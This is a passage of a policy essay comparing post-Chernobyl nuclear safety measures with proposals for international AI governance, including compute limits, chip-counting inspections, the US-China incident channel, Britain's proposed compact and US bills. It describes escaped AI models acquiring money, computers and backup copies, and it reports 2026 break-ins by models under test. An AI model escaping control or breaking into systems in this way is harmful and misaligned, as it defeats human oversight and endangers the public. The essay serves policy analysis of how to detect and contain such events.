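Several proposals in the review add higher limits. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow training above 10^23 operations only in a joint international laboratory, and would forbid it everywhere above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would let only a multinational consortium train models above 10^24 operations. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their limit by risk, and would prohibit development that poses an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

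A ban could act earliest, because it would not depend on a test to find the danger. It would also stop the race between countries, which a limit on the speed of development in only one country can make worse. But it would leave national regulators the least discretion, since they would have to enforce it and could not approve an exception, however good the developer's case.

The compute limits in these drafts are out of date. In 2024 Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 and then published the weights, so Bilge's upper limit would forbid training a model that anyone can already download. Governments could set a higher limit for future training, but they could not recall models already published. A limit based on risk would stay relevant for longer, but someone would have to judge the risk, and the tests for doing so are unreliable.

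A country that secretly broke a ban could gain a decisive lead over those that kept it. Supporters reply that frontier training takes a great many chips, which are easier to trace than software. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without seeing any model weights, much as safeguards inspectors count fuel assemblies without asking how the reactor works. This would help verify compliance while protecting secrets, but it would not show what the chips were used for, and it would become less reliable as dangerous models needed fewer chips.

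Concentrated power is a serious objection to the joint laboratory. It would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitor, so a dishonest director, a coup among its member governments or a single failure of containment could be disastrous. A universal ban would avoid this, but would also forgo any cures and other benefits the banned models might have produced.

### What governments had done by December 2026

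No government had given an international body the power to approve or stop AI development. The most important step came in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a direct channel for incidents. The two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

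Nobody has said publicly when either government must use the US-China incident channel. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The Chinese government's wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American text, is no more specific. Each government therefore decides for itself what to report. The nuclear treaty also leaves that decision to governments, but it lists the accidents it covers and requires governments to answer questions.

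The channel could still be very useful, because it connects the two countries most likely to be the source of an escaped model. They could easily improve it by agreeing to report any loss of model weights or of control over a model, the part of Gomez and colleagues' criteria that doesn't require proof of harm. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would help, but a government might not see an accident at one of its own companies as a threat until the model had spread.

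The American government firmly opposes going much further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 group of major economies not to govern AI. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the competition to continue. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

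Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will try to negotiate it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

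Independent expert checks on AI developers would go beyond anything the nuclear safety convention requires. It is unclear from the announcement whether the experts would answer to their own government or to an international body, and whether they could stop a project. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could reduce the compact to a statement of principles, much as it helped turn the Swiss amendment on reactor safety into the Vienna Declaration.

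In the United States, the White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, but Congress has stronger proposals before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, three of them would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies, as some countries station inspectors at reactors, and make developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

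These bills would strengthen national control and also make an international agreement easier to carry out. A treaty that requires audits or a pause needs someone in each country with legal power to enter a company and give it orders. But Schiff's bill requires approval only for release, and several of the 2026 break-ins involved models that their developers were still testing. Evaluators inside the companies would have a better chance of noticing such a model early.

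### Which Chernobyl instruments would arrive in time

Of the measures adopted after Chernobyl, early warning is the most worth copying, provided that it is much faster. An escaped model might need weeks to secure money, computers and backup copies. If other governments learned of the escape on the first day, cloud companies could look for machines running the model, banks could watch for suspicious payments, and software companies could fix the weaknesses it had used. The warning would need to describe the model's size, the accounts and passwords it had obtained, and the methods it used to break in, rather than isotopes and plume heights.

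Such details could also help a thief find the stray copy first. The sender could reduce this danger by giving the full description only to the companies and agencies that had to act on it. Some leakage would be acceptable, because without the description the people who rent out computers would not know what to look for.

Assistance in its present form applies less well to AI, because it starts only when a government asks for it, and a country hosting a copy of an escaped model may not know that it needs help. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend teams from different safety institutes. These teams would be more useful if governments gave them permission in advance to contact cloud companies in one another's countries.

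Compensation comes after the harm, but the prospect of having to pay it can make a developer more careful. This works well for a break-in that costs a hospital a few million dollars. The incentive weakens for larger accidents because a company cannot pay more than it has, so it would lose no more in court from an accident that killed everyone than from one that bankrupted it. A company worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion of damage risks losing only a tenth of what others would lose. By the same calculation as for a national regulator, it would leave ten times as much expected harm as a company that had to pay for all the damage.

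Peer review happens before an accident, but the nuclear version is much too slow for AI. Between the review meetings of 2023 and 2026, frontier AI went from chatbots that answered questions to agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Reviewers would have to examine each major model before its developer gave it wide access to internal systems, and run their own tests instead of reading a national report.

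Owners closed the most dangerous reactors early when outsiders offered them something they wanted more. It is hard to see what a third country could offer the United States or China in return for slowing down. Each most wants an assurance that the other will slow down too, and only the two of them can provide that.
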